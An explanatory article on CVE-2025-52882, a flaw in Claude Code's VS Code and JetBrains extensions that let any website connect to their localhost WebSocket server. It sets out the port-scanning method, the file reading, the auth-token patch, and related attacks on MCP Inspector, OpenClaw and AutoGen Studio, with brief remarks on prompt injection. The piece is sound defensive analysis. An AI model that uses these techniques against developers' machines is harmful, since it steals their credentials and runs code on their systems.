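# The WebSocket flaw in Claude Code's editor extensions (CVE-2025-52882)

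## How Claude Code was connected to the editor, and why a website could reach it

CVE-2025-52882 is the public catalogue number of a security flaw in the editor extensions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. These extensions are add-ons to the programs in which developers write code. They ran a small server on the developer's own computer so that the agent and the editor could exchange information, and that server accepted every connection, including those from web pages, without checking who was connecting. If a developer had VS Code open with the extension running and visited a malicious site, the site could read files on the machine and, in limited cases, run code there. The site could learn less from JetBrains editors. Anthropic disclosed the flaw in June 2025 and released a fix.

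### What the agent needed from the editor

The Claude Code command-line interface (CLI) runs in a terminal, the window where a developer types commands. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, and one of Anthropic's Claude models works on it by reading and editing files and running commands.

A terminal is enough for this, but awkward. Proposed edits scroll past as text, and the CLI has no access to which lines the developer has selected in the editor, which file is open, or where the editor has flagged an error. Anthropic's *IDE integrations* (2025), a documentation page that survives in a copy from 25 May of that year, lists what the extensions added. Proposed changes could open in the editor's diff viewer, which compares the old text with the new. The extension automatically shared the current selection or tab with Claude Code, along with "diagnostics", the errors and warnings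 that the editor attaches to code. A keyboard shortcut inserted a reference to particular lines into the developer's request.

That list leaves out the function that would interest an attacker most, which is running code in a Jupyter notebook. A Jupyter notebook is a document that mixes text with blocks of code, called cells, which run one at a time. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025), an analysis from the research arm of the monitoring company Datadog, lists running notebook code among the unpatched server's functions, so the vulnerable versions already had it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the CLI uses this function to run cells through VS Code when the developer is working in a notebook.

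Anthropic introduced the extensions as a beta for VS Code and JetBrains in its *Claude 4* announcement, which also made Claude Code itself generally available. Anthropic's changelog dates general availability to 22 May 2025, but the vulnerable code had probably been out for some days by then. NIST, the US standards agency that maintains the National Vulnerability Database, lists 0.2.116 as the first affected version of the VS Code extension and 0.1.1 as the first for JetBrains. The changelog dates version 0.2.108 to 13 May and 0.2.117 to 17 May, which would put 0.2.116 in the middle of the month. This estimate is rough because the changelog tracks the CLI, does not mention the extension in its May entries, and often gives a whole batch of versions the same date.

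The flaw dates from the integration of May 2025, which is easy to confuse with a later product. Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* (2025) announced that later product, a graphical VS Code extension with its own sidebar, on 29 September. Its documentation, *VS Code Extension (Beta)*, lists the May integration under "Legacy CLI Integration".

Typing `claude` in VS Code's built-in terminal installed the extension automatically. The same happened in Cursor and Windsurf, two editors that other companies derived from VS Code. Users of JetBrains editors such as PyCharm and IntelliJ installed it from a marketplace, though running Claude Code in the editor's terminal could also install it. In JetBrains editors, it took effect only after a full restart.

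### How the CLI found the extension

The CLI and the extension are separate programs, so they needed a way to find each other and a common message format. The most detailed description of the early arrangement comes from outsiders. Coder's *claudecode.nvim* is an extension for another editor, Neovim, whose author built it by reverse-engineering Anthropic's. Glama's *Claude Code WebSocket Protocol Documentation* carries a set of third-party notes that draw on that work. The notes mention Claude Code 1.0.30, so somebody revised them after the fix, which came in version 1.0.24 of the VS Code extension. But the connection file they describe has no auth token, the secret that the fix introduced, and in that respect they match the older design. The sequence ran like this:

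1. The extension opened a WebSocket server on the developer's machine. A WebSocket is a two-way connection that stays open. The server listened on a free port, one of the numbers that let many programs share a single network address. The port varied, usually somewhere between 10000 and 65535.
2. The extension wrote a lock file, a small text file in the `ide` folder of Claude Code's configuration directory. The port number served as the file's name. Inside were a process ID, the paths of the open project folders, the name of the editor and the type of connection.
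3. The CLI scanned that folder for lock files. In the editor's own terminal it then connected without further ado; in any other terminal the developer typed `/ide` to make the connection.
4. The CLI opened a WebSocket to the port it had found.
5. The CLI sent requests, and the extension carried them out and replied.

The server had to be listening before the CLI could find it, so the port was open whenever the extension was active, whether or not the developer was using Claude Code.

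The requests used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard. Under MCP, an AI application calls "tools", which are functions that another program offers, such as searching a database or, in this case, opening a diff. The program that offers the tools is the server, and the AI application is the client. Here the extension was the server and the CLI was the client.

The messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a text format for asking another program to run a function. A request contains the name of a method, its parameters and an identifier. The reply repeats the identifier and adds either a result or an error. MCP also has a request that returns the list of a server's tools, so a client, including a malicious one, can find out what it can call without prior knowledge of the extension.

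A WebSocket was an unusual choice for MCP. According to Datadog Security Labs, the specification provides for standard input and output, streaming HTTP and, in earlier versions, server-sent events (SSE, which Datadog's article mistakenly expands as "server-side encryption"). With standard input and output, the client starts the server as a child process and exchanges messages with it through a private channel, so there is no port for an outsider to find. That method does not suit an extension that is already running inside the editor when the CLI starts, which may be why Anthropic did not use it.

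A WebSocket suits an editor that reports each new selection. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011), the internet standard for such connections, was written for similar uses, such as chat, games and stock tickers, where both sides need to send at any moment and repeated HTTP requests are wasteful.

The early versions had no check at step 4. Datadog found that the extension did not authenticate or authorize clients before the patch. It treated anything that connected to it as the CLI.

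### Why the browser let the page through

Most web pages contain JavaScript, code from the site that runs in the visitor's browser. Browsers restrict this code chiefly through the same-origin policy. An origin consists of a scheme (`http` or `https`), a host name and a port, and a script from one origin may not read most responses from another. If a page on one site requests account details from a bank over HTTP, the browser may well send the request, but it withholds the reply from the script unless the bank's server has explicitly permitted that site to read it. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants the contents of a file, because the contents are in the reply.

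The same-origin policy does not restrict WebSockets in this way. A script can try to open one to a different site or to the visitor's own machine, and if the server accepts the connection, the script can send messages and read the replies.

Fette and Melnikov provided a different protection, which depends on the server. A WebSocket starts as an HTTP request, and a browser must include in that request an Origin header, which gives the origin of the script opening the connection. The script cannot forge this header. A server that wants connections only from certain sites can compare the header with a list and reject any others with an error, normally HTTP's "403 Forbidden".

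The standard says that browsers "MUST" send the header, which is an absolute requirement. Servers "SHOULD" check it, which is a strong recommendation, and it applies only to servers that are not meant to accept input from every web page. A server without the check still works normally with the client it was built for, so ordinary testing does not reveal that it would work equally well with other clients.

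The opening exchange also includes a check on the server. The client sends a random 16-byte value; the server appends a fixed string from the standard, hashes the result and sends the hash back. This proves to the client that the server received a WebSocket request and understands the protocol, which keeps a web page from using WebSockets to talk to, for example, a mail server that doesn't support them. The check does not establish who the client is, because the string is public and the browser performs the client's half of the exchange for any page that opens a connection.

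An Origin check would have been simple for Claude Code. The intended client was a terminal program, so the extension could have refused every request that carried a website's origin. NIST classifies the flaw as "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets". The extension also had no authentication, although Datadog's title calls the flaw an "authentication bypass". The Origin header is reliable only when it comes from a browser. Fette and Melnikov warn that any other program on the machine can put any value in that field, so a server has to authenticate its clients to keep such programs out. The standard leaves the method to the implementer and mentions cookies, HTTP authentication and TLS (the encryption layer of the web) as options. Either an Origin check or a secret unknown to the page would have kept websites out. Anthropic's patch added a secret, the auth token.

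### Why localhost was not a barrier

The early design's one real restriction was that the extension bound its server to localhost, the address (usually 127.0.0.1) that programs on one computer use to reach each other without using the network. Another machine on the same office or café network could not connect. The third-party notes on Glama list this binding as the connection's security measure, and a comment in their sample code gives security as the reason for it. They reflect a natural assumption that if only local programs can connect, then only the user's own programs can.

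JavaScript from a remote site runs in the browser on the visitor's own computer. If it opens a connection to localhost, that connection starts and ends on the same computer, so the server receives it as a local connection, just like the CLI's. Datadog Security Labs confirmed this with a demonstration in which a page from a remote host connected to the extension and read a test file. Datadog noted in August 2025 that browsers showed no warning when a page connected to localhost. Some browsers have since begun to ask the user for permission.

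The varying port was a smaller obstacle. A web page cannot read the lock file on the developer's disk, where the CLI looks up the port number, but a script on the page can try port numbers one after another, and there are only 65,536 of them.

Local servers had caused the same problem well before AI coding agents. In December 2018, Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero security team publicly disclosed a flaw in Logitech Options, a program for customizing the company's mice and keyboards. The program ran a WebSocket server on the user's machine and did not check the Origin header, so any website could connect. The server required clients to supply the process ID of a program belonging to the user, but process IDs are usually short numbers and it allowed unlimited guesses. A page that guessed correctly could change the settings of the user's devices and use those settings to send keystrokes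 to the computer.

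## What a malicious website could do

An attack on the Claude Code extension would have worked much like one on Logitech's program, except that there was no process ID to guess. Datadog Security Labs describes four steps. A developer with the editor open visits a page containing the attacker's JavaScript. The script tries to open WebSockets to one localhost port after another. Eventually it reaches the extension's server, which accepts the connection as it would the CLI's. The script then calls the extension's tools and reads the results.

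The attacker could place the script on their own site, on a legitimate site they had broken into, or in an advertisement, which Datadog notes could expose many visitors at once. The developer only had to keep the page open until the script found the port, without clicking on anything.

### Finding the port

According to Anthropic's current documentation, the server uses a random port between 10000 and 65535, the same range that the third-party notes give for the older design. That range contains 55,536 possible ports, or just under 16 bits.

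A script can quickly check whether it has guessed the right port. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025), which describes a set of tests for what a browser exposes, recommends WebSockets for scanning localhost because each attempt clearly succeeds or fails within a short time. Ordinary companies use the technique too. In *Web Weirdness* (2023), a post on the blog text/plain, Eric Lawrence of Microsoft describes how Fidelity Investments' login page tries 16 localhost ports, most of them associated with remote-control software, apparently to detect fraud. Fidelity's script cannot communicate with those programs because they do not use WebSockets. At best, it can work out from timing and errors whether something is listening. Claude Code's extension did use WebSockets, so a correct guess gave a malicious script a working connection.

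Browsers do slow such a search down. The source code of Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome and Edge are built, delays new WebSocket attempts when many others are pending or have failed. At its longest the delay is a random 1 to 5 seconds. Chromium's tests also give a limit of 255 pending connections per browser process. If 255 attempts run at once and each takes 3 seconds, the script gets through 85 ports a second. This rate is an assumption worked out from the code, and nobody measured it in an attack on Claude Code. At that speed the whole range takes about 11 minutes:

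55,536 ports ÷ 85 ports per second ≈ 653 seconds

On average, the script would find the port halfway through its search, after about five and a half minutes. At an assumed 10 ports a second, the average rises to 46 minutes, and at 1,000 a second it falls to 28 seconds. Many developers leave tabs open for longer than 46 minutes. For comparison, finding a random 128-bit number, an ordinary size for a secret key, by trying 85 values a second would take around 10<sup>29</sup> years.

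### What each editor exposed

Datadog published a video of its demonstration, in which the page found the server on port 42603 by brute force, checked that it was responding, requested its list of tools and called one of them to read the test file. Datadog points out that a real attacker could have read the files where developers keep their Amazon cloud credentials. Datadog withheld the code, so outsiders cannot easily rerun the test, but Anthropic confirmed in its advisory that a website could read files this way.

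The advisory, which OSV's *Claude Code Improper Authorization via websocket connections from arbitrary origins* (2025) reproduces in a public database of vulnerabilities, separates the consequences by editor. In VS Code and editors derived from it, such as Cursor, Windsurf and VSCodium, an attacker could:

- read arbitrary files
- see which files were open in the editor
- receive the developer's selections and the editor's diagnostics
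- run code, if the developer had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt

In JetBrains editors, including IntelliJ, PyCharm and Android Studio, an attacker could get the user's selected text and lists of open files and syntax errors. The advisory doesn't mention reading files or executing code in these editors.

The flaw was more serious in VS Code than in JetBrains editors mainly because it let an attacker read arbitrary files. The attacker could choose any file, including those outside the developer's current project. Private keys and saved passwords are often stored in predictable places in a user's home directory. In a JetBrains editor, the attacker had to wait for the developer to select text, which might include a password but would more often be a few lines of code. File names and syntax errors could also reveal something about an unreleased product, but they would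 be of little use for breaking into other systems.

### Running code in a notebook

The "malicious prompt" in the advisory is almost certainly a confirmation dialog in the editor, and not a prompt in the sense of text for a language model. Anthropic's documentation explains how the dialog works in the current version:

1. The extension adds the code to the open notebook, in a new cell below all the others.
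2. The editor jumps to that cell, so that the developer can see it.
3. A menu offers two choices, Execute or Cancel.

The tool runs nothing if the developer cancels or closes the menu, if no notebook is active, if Microsoft's Jupyter extension is missing, or if the notebook uses a language other than Python.

The versions from May and June 2025 may have differed in detail, but they must have had some form of confirmation, since according to the advisory the attack depended on the user's acceptance.

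The need for the user's approval makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. A developer already using Claude in a notebook would expect occasional requests to run code and might approve one without reading the cell. Once approved, Python code in a notebook can normally do whatever the user's own account can do, including starting other programs. The "limited situations" in the advisory restrict when an attacker could run code, but not what that code could do.

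### How severe the flaw was

The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts a list of judgments about a flaw, called a vector, into a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, the nonprofit that maintains the system, defines version 4.0 in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). GitHub, which assigned the CVE number, scored this flaw 8.8, or "High". GCVE's *Claude Code IDE extensions allow websocket connections from arbitrary origins* (2025) reproduces the full public record, including that score. NIST shows GitHub's score in NVD's *CVE-2025-52882 Detail* but has not provided its own.

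Five of the vector's eleven values describe how hard the attack is:

- Attack vector: Network. The attacker can be anywhere on the internet, even though the server listens only on localhost.
- Attack complexity: Low. The attacker has no security mechanism to defeat and no secret to obtain. FIRST defines a secret as information that no amount of reconnaissance can reveal, so a port number does not qualify. The number of attempts does not count either.
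- Attack requirements: Present. Success depends on conditions on the victim's machine. The record does not name them, but an editor with the extension running is an obvious one.
- Privileges required: None. The page needs no account or password.
- User interaction: Passive. The victim does something ordinary, such as loading a page, without knowingly helping the attacker.

The other six values describe the damage, three for the vulnerable system and three for any other systems the attack affects. In both sets, the impact is High for confidentiality and integrity and None for availability. The attacker's ability to read files justifies the confidentiality rating, since FIRST gives a stolen administrator's password as an example of High.

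The integrity rating is harder to defend. Integrity concerns unauthorized changes to data, and the advisory describes only one way to make them, which is to run code in a notebook. That requires the developer to accept a prompt, which FIRST lists as an example of Active interaction. The vector therefore combines the low effort of reading files with the greater damage of executing code, and neither attack fits all eleven values. FIRST tells scorers to assume a reasonable worst case, which may explain the combination.

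Other databases used the older CVSS 3.1 and reached very different scores. GitLab's advisory database gives 9.3, or "Critical". Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-52882 @anthropic-ai/claude-code* (2025), from a security-testing company, lists a 3.1 vector that works out at 4.3, or "Medium", although the same page also lists the 4.0 vector and an overall level of "High".

| | GitHub | GitLab | Fluid Attacks |
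|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS version | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Base score | 8.8 | 9.3 | 4.3 (calculated from the vector) |
| Privileges required | None | None | Low |
| User interaction | Passive | Required | None |
| Confidentiality | High | High | None |
| Integrity | High | High | Low |

Fluid Attacks' CVSS 3.1 vector does not match the advisory. It rates confidentiality impact as None, meaning the attacker learns nothing, but the advisory lists file reading first among the consequences. The vector also assumes the attacker already has some privileges, which a web page did not need, and omits the need for the victim to visit the page.

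GitLab's vector is more consistent because CVSS 3.1 has only two values for user interaction, None and Required, so visiting a page and approving a notebook cell both count as Required. But the score depends heavily on the notebook. If integrity is changed to None, so that only file theft counts, the score falls to 7.4, which is still "High". If confidentiality is also lowered to Low, which seems fair for JetBrains editors, the score is 4.7. None of the databases gives a separate score for JetBrains users.

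Datadog's article calls the flaw "critical" in its first sentence but lists the score as 8.8 (High). It also says the flaw potentially enabled "remote command execution". The advisory supports this only for VS Code and its derivatives, and only with an open notebook and the developer's approval. Datadog says the attack needed no interaction beyond visiting a website, which is correct for reading files but not for running code. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose assessment GCVE includes, rates the technical impact as "partial" and the attack as not automatable.

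The "High" severity rating is fair for VS Code users because of file reading alone. A malicious page could have stolen their credentials when they visited it, even if they had never opened a notebook.

### How this differs from prompt injection

Many attacks on AI agents use prompt injection. The attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page or a code repository, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. The attacker can use the agent's tools only through the model, which may ignore the planted text. The agent may also ask the user for permission before it acts.

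OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) describes another flaw in Claude Code, which allowed too many commands to run without confirmation and so could read a file and send its contents over the network. The victim's loss would have been much the same as with CVE-2025-52882, but to exploit this flaw reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted content into the model's context window, the text that the model works from. A later flaw, listed by the vulnerability-monitoring service Intruder, could let an attacker run code outside Claude Code's sandbox. To exploit it reliably, the attacker needed the user to download a malicious repository containing a prompt injection and run Claude Code on it.

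With CVE-2025-52882, the web page called the tools itself. Claude never received the request, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have offered no protection. Restrictions in the CLI would not have helped either. Anthropic's current CLI, for example, hides all but two of the server's tools from the model, but a page connected directly to the server would bypass that filter. The notebook confirmation still applied because the editor showed it whenever any client tried to run a cell.

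A secret shared by the CLI and the extension blocks connections from web pages, but it does not stop prompt injection, because a model that follows planted instructions acts through the CLI, which already has the secret.

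## The disclosure, the patch and the design since

Anthropic released the version containing that secret, the auth token, on 13 June 2025 and disclosed the flaw ten days later. The first vulnerable version probably appeared in mid-May, so websites could reach the extension for about four weeks before developers had a fix to install.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June | Anthropic releases the patch |
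| 20 June | GitHub reserves the number CVE-2025-52882 |
| 23 June | Anthropic publishes its advisory |
| 24 June | GitHub publishes the CVE record |
| 26 August | Datadog Security Labs publishes its analysis |

Anthropic gives the patch date in its advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025) reproduces. The dates for the CVE number and record are timestamps in the record, which GCVE reproduces in full.

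Companies often release a fix before they describe the flaw, so that most users have updated by the time attackers know what to look for. The advisory doesn't explain the ten-day gap, but this is the likely reason. The delay gave only partial protection, because Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and anyone could have compared the new package with the old one. Datadog Security Labs later found the change this way, after using tools to make the compressed code readable.

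### Affected versions and the need to restart

In VS Code and the editors derived from it, the flaw affected versions 0.2.116 through 1.0.23 of the extension, and version 1.0.24 fixed it. In JetBrains editors it affected versions 0.1.1 through 0.1.8, and 0.1.9 fixed it.

The JetBrains version numbers appear only in the written description of the flaw. The machine-readable part of the record lists a single product, `claude-code`, with the VS Code version range. A security scanner that relied on that part alone could miss a vulnerable JetBrains extension.

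Claude Code automatically updates itself and its extensions when a developer launches it, and Datadog reports that the extension's configuration in VS Code forces the update. Anthropic and Datadog still told users to restart. An update replaces the extension's files on disk, but an editor that is already open keeps the old code in memory, and the old server keeps listening until that process ends. Someone who kept VS Code open for a week after the update could have had version 1.0.24 on disk and an unprotected server running.

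Datadog tells VS Code users that they were vulnerable before 24 June, but that is the date of the CVE record. Developers were vulnerable until they updated and restarted, whether that was on 13 June or in July.

People who had stopped using Claude Code may have been slower to get the fix. The update Anthropic describes starts when the developer launches Claude Code, but the vulnerable server started with the extension. Someone who tried Claude Code once in May and left the extension installed would have opened the port in every editor session without triggering that update. VS Code's own updater probably reached many of these people.

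By late August, according to Datadog, Anthropic had removed all the vulnerable versions from the extension stores. This stopped new installations of them but did not remove the copies that developers already had. In its August 2025 advisory on the command allowlist flaw, which GitLab (2025) reproduces, Anthropic wrote that it had deprecated versions of Claude Code before 1.0.24 and forced them to update, which dealt with at least some of those copies. Version 1.0.24 fixed the WebSocket flaw, which may be why Anthropic chose it as the cut-off.

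### Who found it, and whether anyone exploited it

Nobody has publicly taken or received credit for finding the flaw. The CVE record lists the discovery as "UNKNOWN", which may only mean that no one filled in the field. Snyk's *Improper Authorization Affecting @anthropic-ai/claude-code package* (2025), an entry in the security company's vulnerability database, also lists the credit as "Unknown". Datadog explains the flaw and demonstrates an attack but does not claim the discovery.

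Anthropic credits outside researchers in other cases. Its advisory on the allowlist flaw thanks a reporter by their username on HackerOne, a service through which researchers report flaws to companies. The lack of such thanks here is equally consistent with a discovery by Anthropic's own staff and with an outside reporter who wanted to stay anonymous.

There is no public report of anyone using the flaw against real users. It also appears to be absent from CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. RadicalNotion.AI, which aggregates vulnerability data, counts 34 CVE records for Claude Code in *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* and finds none of them in the catalogue. The flaw's NVD entry lacks the notice that NIST adds when a flaw is in the catalogue.

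CISA marked the flaw's exploitation status as "poc", for proof of concept, on 24 June, about 40 minutes after GitHub published the record and two months before Datadog showed its video. CISA also uses this label for flaws with a well-known method of attack, so it doesn't necessarily mean that attack code was in circulation. Connecting to a local WebSocket server that doesn't check its clients was a well-known method by 2025.

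The flaw has a low score in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. stack.watch's *Claude Code VSCode Extension WebSocket Security Flaw (v0.2.116-1.0.23)* (2025) lists an estimate of 0.36%, and Snyk lists 0.11%. Both figures put the flaw at about the 30th percentile, so roughly 70% of scored vulnerabilities have a higher estimate. Because EPSS estimates only future use, a score from after the patch is weak evidence of whether attackers used the flaw in the weeks before it.

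The lack of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring, because an attack would have left few traces. The connection between the page and the extension stayed on the developer's computer, so a company monitoring its network would not have recorded it. The page would then have sent the stolen data out over an ordinary encrypted web connection. A developer whose cloud credentials were stolen this way would have had little reason to suspect a web page.

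### How the token keeps websites out

Datadog compared the code before and after the patch and found that the essential change was an auth token, which the extension now stores in the lock file and verifies whenever a client tries to connect. The CLI already read that file to find the port, so it could get the token there too, and developers had nothing new to configure.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, the CLI must present the token in an HTTP header named `X-Claude-Code-Ide-Authorization`. Headers are labelled fields at the start of an HTTP request. The CLI sends this one in the request that opens the WebSocket, so the extension can reject a client before it calls any tools.

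A malicious page could once have used the extension to read any file. It would now need the token to do so, and it doesn't know the token because it cannot read the lock file.

Even a web page that had obtained the right token could not send it. When JavaScript opens a WebSocket, it can supply an address and an optional list of subprotocols, which are names for the message formats the client can use. The browser writes the headers itself, and the script cannot add any. Scripts can add headers to some ordinary HTTP requests, but browsers don't let them turn such a request into a WebSocket.

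The token's length matters mainly for defending against other programs on the machine, which can set any header, because a web page cannot submit a guess. Anthropic's documentation describes the token only as random. The documentation for Coder's Neovim extension, which works with the same CLI, gives a length of 128 bits, which allows about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> times as many values as there are ports in the extension's range. A local program making a million guesses a second would take about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> years on average to find a token of that length.

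### Which weakness the patch fixed

Databases classify this flaw differently under the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software error. GCVE's *GHSA-9F65-56V6-GXW7* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory, lists both "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets" (CWE-1385) and "Improper Authorization" (CWE-285). The CVE record and NVD list only missing origin validation, while Snyk lists only improper authorization.

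Missing origin validation means the server does not properly verify where a WebSocket connection comes from. Improper authorization is broader and covers any failure to check whether someone may use a resource or perform an action. The unpatched extension had both flaws, but missing origin validation describes the attack more precisely because it identifies how a website could connect to the server.

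The patch addresses improper authorization more directly than it addresses the missing origin check. The extension now requires a token to connect and accepts any client that has it, whatever the client's origin. Neither Datadog's account of the patch nor Anthropic's documentation mentions a check of the Origin header, so the extension may still ignore it.

That would be a small omission, because the token keeps out both websites and programs that could forge the header. On a shared development server, for example, every account can normally reach localhost, so another user's program could have connected to the unpatched extension, but it cannot guess the token that the patched version requires. An Origin check would still add useful protection if Anthropic ever let clients send the token in the connection's address, because a web page can choose that address.

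### The server today

Anthropic now documents the server in some detail. It still listens only on localhost, and users cannot choose the port. The extension generates a new token each time it activates, so a token leaked through an old backup, for example, is useless once the editor has restarted.

The lock file has Unix permissions of 0600, so only its owner, the user running VS Code, can read or write it. Its folder has permissions of 0700, which keep other users out. An administrator can override both.

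The connection between the CLI and the extension is unencrypted. Anthropic argues that TLS would add no protection, because the traffic never leaves the machine and any process able to capture it could also read the token from the lock file. This is usually right, because capturing local traffic usually requires administrator rights. On some shared machines, however, administrators let ordinary accounts capture traffic for network troubleshooting without giving them access to other people's files. Such an account could see the token when the CLI sends it. This exception is narrow and does not apply to websites, which cannot capture traffic.

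The CLI filters the server's tools so that Claude can use only two, apparently one that fetches the editor's errors and warnings and one that runs code in a notebook. The server still has to provide others because the CLI itself uses them.

A program that connected with a stolen token would bypass that filter, along with any company rules in Claude Code that restrict which tools the agent may call or which files it may read. The notebook confirmation would still apply. It is required even when a company rule allows Claude to use the notebook tool.

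### Software that can read the token

The token does not protect against malicious software already running under the developer's account. Such software can read the port and token from the lock file and connect as the CLI does. It would gain little from this, because it can usually read the developer's files and run code without the extension and without a confirmation dialog. The connection might still give it the text the developer has selected or the list of open files.

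Cursor's *Security notice* describes malicious code of this kind in a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension, which was available in Cursor's extension marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. Anthropic had not developed the tampered version, and Cursor says it affected no more than 5,000 users. The code collected details of the user's machine and tried to install a lasting back door for remote access, but on most machines it lacked the administrator rights to complete the installation.

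The attackers did not exploit CVE-2025-52882. Their code ran inside the editor as the extension itself, so an auth token could not have stopped them. Cursor's warning covered both people who had updated to the tampered version and those who had newly installed it. In June 2025, an automatic update had been the quickest way to get the auth token onto developers' machines.

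## The same weakness in other AI agents, and the response of browsers

On 13 June 2025, the day it released the Claude Code patch, Anthropic also fixed a similar but worse flaw in another of its developer tools. Over the next year, researchers found two more, in the agent programs OpenClaw and Microsoft's AutoGen Studio. Each program ran a server on the user's own computer and trusted connections that a web page could make. During the same period, browsers began to ask users for permission before letting a page make such connections.

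### MCP Inspector

Developers use the MCP Inspector to test MCP servers. It has a browser interface and a proxy, which starts the server under test and relays messages to it. To start a server, the interface sends the proxy a command to run. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy ran any command it received without authenticating the sender. NVD's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025) lists the weakness as missing authentication and shows GitHub's score of 9.4 ("Critical").

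This attack took fewer steps than the one against Claude Code. The proxy used port 6277 by default, so a malicious page did not have to search for the port, and a single HTTP request was enough. The same-origin policy did not prevent the attack, because the proxy ran the command when the request arrived and the attacker did not need to read the reply. The command ran under the developer's account, without a notebook or a confirmation dialog.

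An attacker on the same network did not need a web page. Tenable, a security company that reported the flaw, notes in its advisory *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution* that the proxy had no network restrictions. Tenable's longer account explains that the proxy listened by default on all the computer's network interfaces, not just localhost. Lumelsky (2025) reports in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* finding copies that were open to the whole internet.

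GitHub's vectors for the Inspector and the Claude Code extension differ in only three of their eleven values. The Inspector gets High for both availability impacts, which makes sense because an attacker who can run any command can also delete files or stop programs. Its rating of None for attack requirements is odd, because the Inspector had to be running, just as the extension did.

Datadog Security Labs dates the report to 26 March 2025 and the patch to 13 June, 79 days later. Tenable's log of its correspondence with Anthropic gives the same dates. On 18 April, Lumelsky's employer, Oligo Security, sent a second report with a demonstration of the attack from a public website. About a month later, Anthropic released the first vulnerable Claude Code extension. Separate teams may have built the two tools. Since both flaws were patched on the same day, work on one may have led Anthropic to the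 other, but this is only a guess.

As of version 0.14.1, the proxy requires a random session token unless the developer turns this off, listens only on localhost, and rejects requests from web pages other than the Inspector's own interface. According to Lumelsky, it also checks the Host header, which names the server that the browser is trying to reach. This check stops DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address behind their own domain name so that it leads to the visitor's machine. The browser then treats the attacker's page and the local server as one origin, but the Host header still contains the attacker's domain.

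### ClawJacked

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's computer and connects to messaging apps, calendars and developer tools. Its central component, the gateway, is a WebSocket server on localhost. Unlike the unpatched Claude Code extension, the gateway required clients to authenticate with a long random token or a password. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), published on 26 February, describes how a web page could guess the password. The flaw became known as ClawJacked.

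OpenClaw limited the rate of password guesses but exempted connections from localhost. It did not slow, count or log failed attempts from there. Oasis Security's researchers managed hundreds of guesses a second using only JavaScript in a browser. At 300 guesses a second, for example, a script would try 100,000 passwords in under six minutes. With a limit of ten guesses a minute, that would take almost a week.

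In addition to the password, the gateway normally required the user to approve each new device, but it automatically approved devices that connected from localhost. A page that guessed the password could therefore register as a trusted device without the user seeing anything.

The attacker then had administrator-level control of the gateway. They could read its configuration and logs, list the user's connected devices and send messages to the agent. They could, for example, have the agent search the user's Slack history for passwords or run commands on a connected computer. This attacker benefited from access to the model, which an attack on Claude Code's extension bypassed.

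The OpenClaw team rated the flaw High and released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report. Oasis Security doesn't explain what the fix changed.

Some press reports identify ClawJacked as CVE-2026-25253, but that number belongs to a different OpenClaw flaw. Oasis Security's article contains no CVE number. A machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents claims that attackers exploited ClawJacked, but Oasis Security reports only its own demonstration.

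### AutoJack

The attacks on the Inspector and OpenClaw from a website required a person to open the malicious page. In an attack that Microsoft (2026) calls AutoJack, an AI agent opened the page.

The target was AutoGen Studio, an interface for building and testing agents with AutoGen, Microsoft Research's multi-agent framework. A development version included a WebSocket server on localhost that could start MCP servers. Like the MCP Inspector's proxy, it let the client choose the command, here in the connection's address, and did not check that the command was for an MCP server.

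AutoGen Studio offered several ways to require a login, but the code that enforced them skipped the MCP connection. The designers had expected the WebSocket code to do its own check, and nobody had written that check. A developer who turned on GitHub login protected the ordinary web interface but left this connection open.

For its demonstration, Microsoft built a small agent that summarizes web pages and gave it the address of a malicious page. The agent loaded the page in a headless browser, which has no visible window. A script on the page connected to AutoGen Studio, which then launched the Windows calculator. The model did not have to follow any instruction in the page's text. An agent could be sent to such a page by a prompt injection elsewhere or by a user asking for a summary of it.

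The server did check the Origin header, and accepted only pages from localhost. Microsoft says that this check works for a person's browser but not for an agent's, because whatever the agent loads "inherits the localhost identity". That is hard to reconcile with the WebSocket standard, under which a browser takes the header from the page's address, wherever the browser is running. A page from an attacker's site should therefore have failed the check in the agent's browser too. Microsoft ran the demonstration on a single workstation, so its test page may have come from localhost. An agent that can run code could get past the check more easily by forging the header.

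The maintainers stopped clients from putting the command in the WebSocket's address and made the MCP connection go through the normal login check. The check helps only if the developer has turned on authentication, which is optional. The vulnerable code never reached a published package, so it affected only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its development branch before the fix.

### How browsers now ask for permission

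Chrome's developers were already working on a restriction when Anthropic disclosed the Claude Code flaw. Chrome (2025) announced it on 9 June 2025 as Local Network Access. The stated aims were to protect routers and other devices from malicious websites and to stop sites from identifying visitors by their local networks, and the announcement did not mention AI agents.

MDN's *Local network access*, a reference page for web developers, explains how the feature sorts addresses into three groups. Public addresses are reachable from anywhere on the internet, local ones only from the same network, and loopback ones, such as 127.0.0.1, only from the same machine. When a public website tries to connect to a local or loopback address, the browser asks the user whether to allow the connection.

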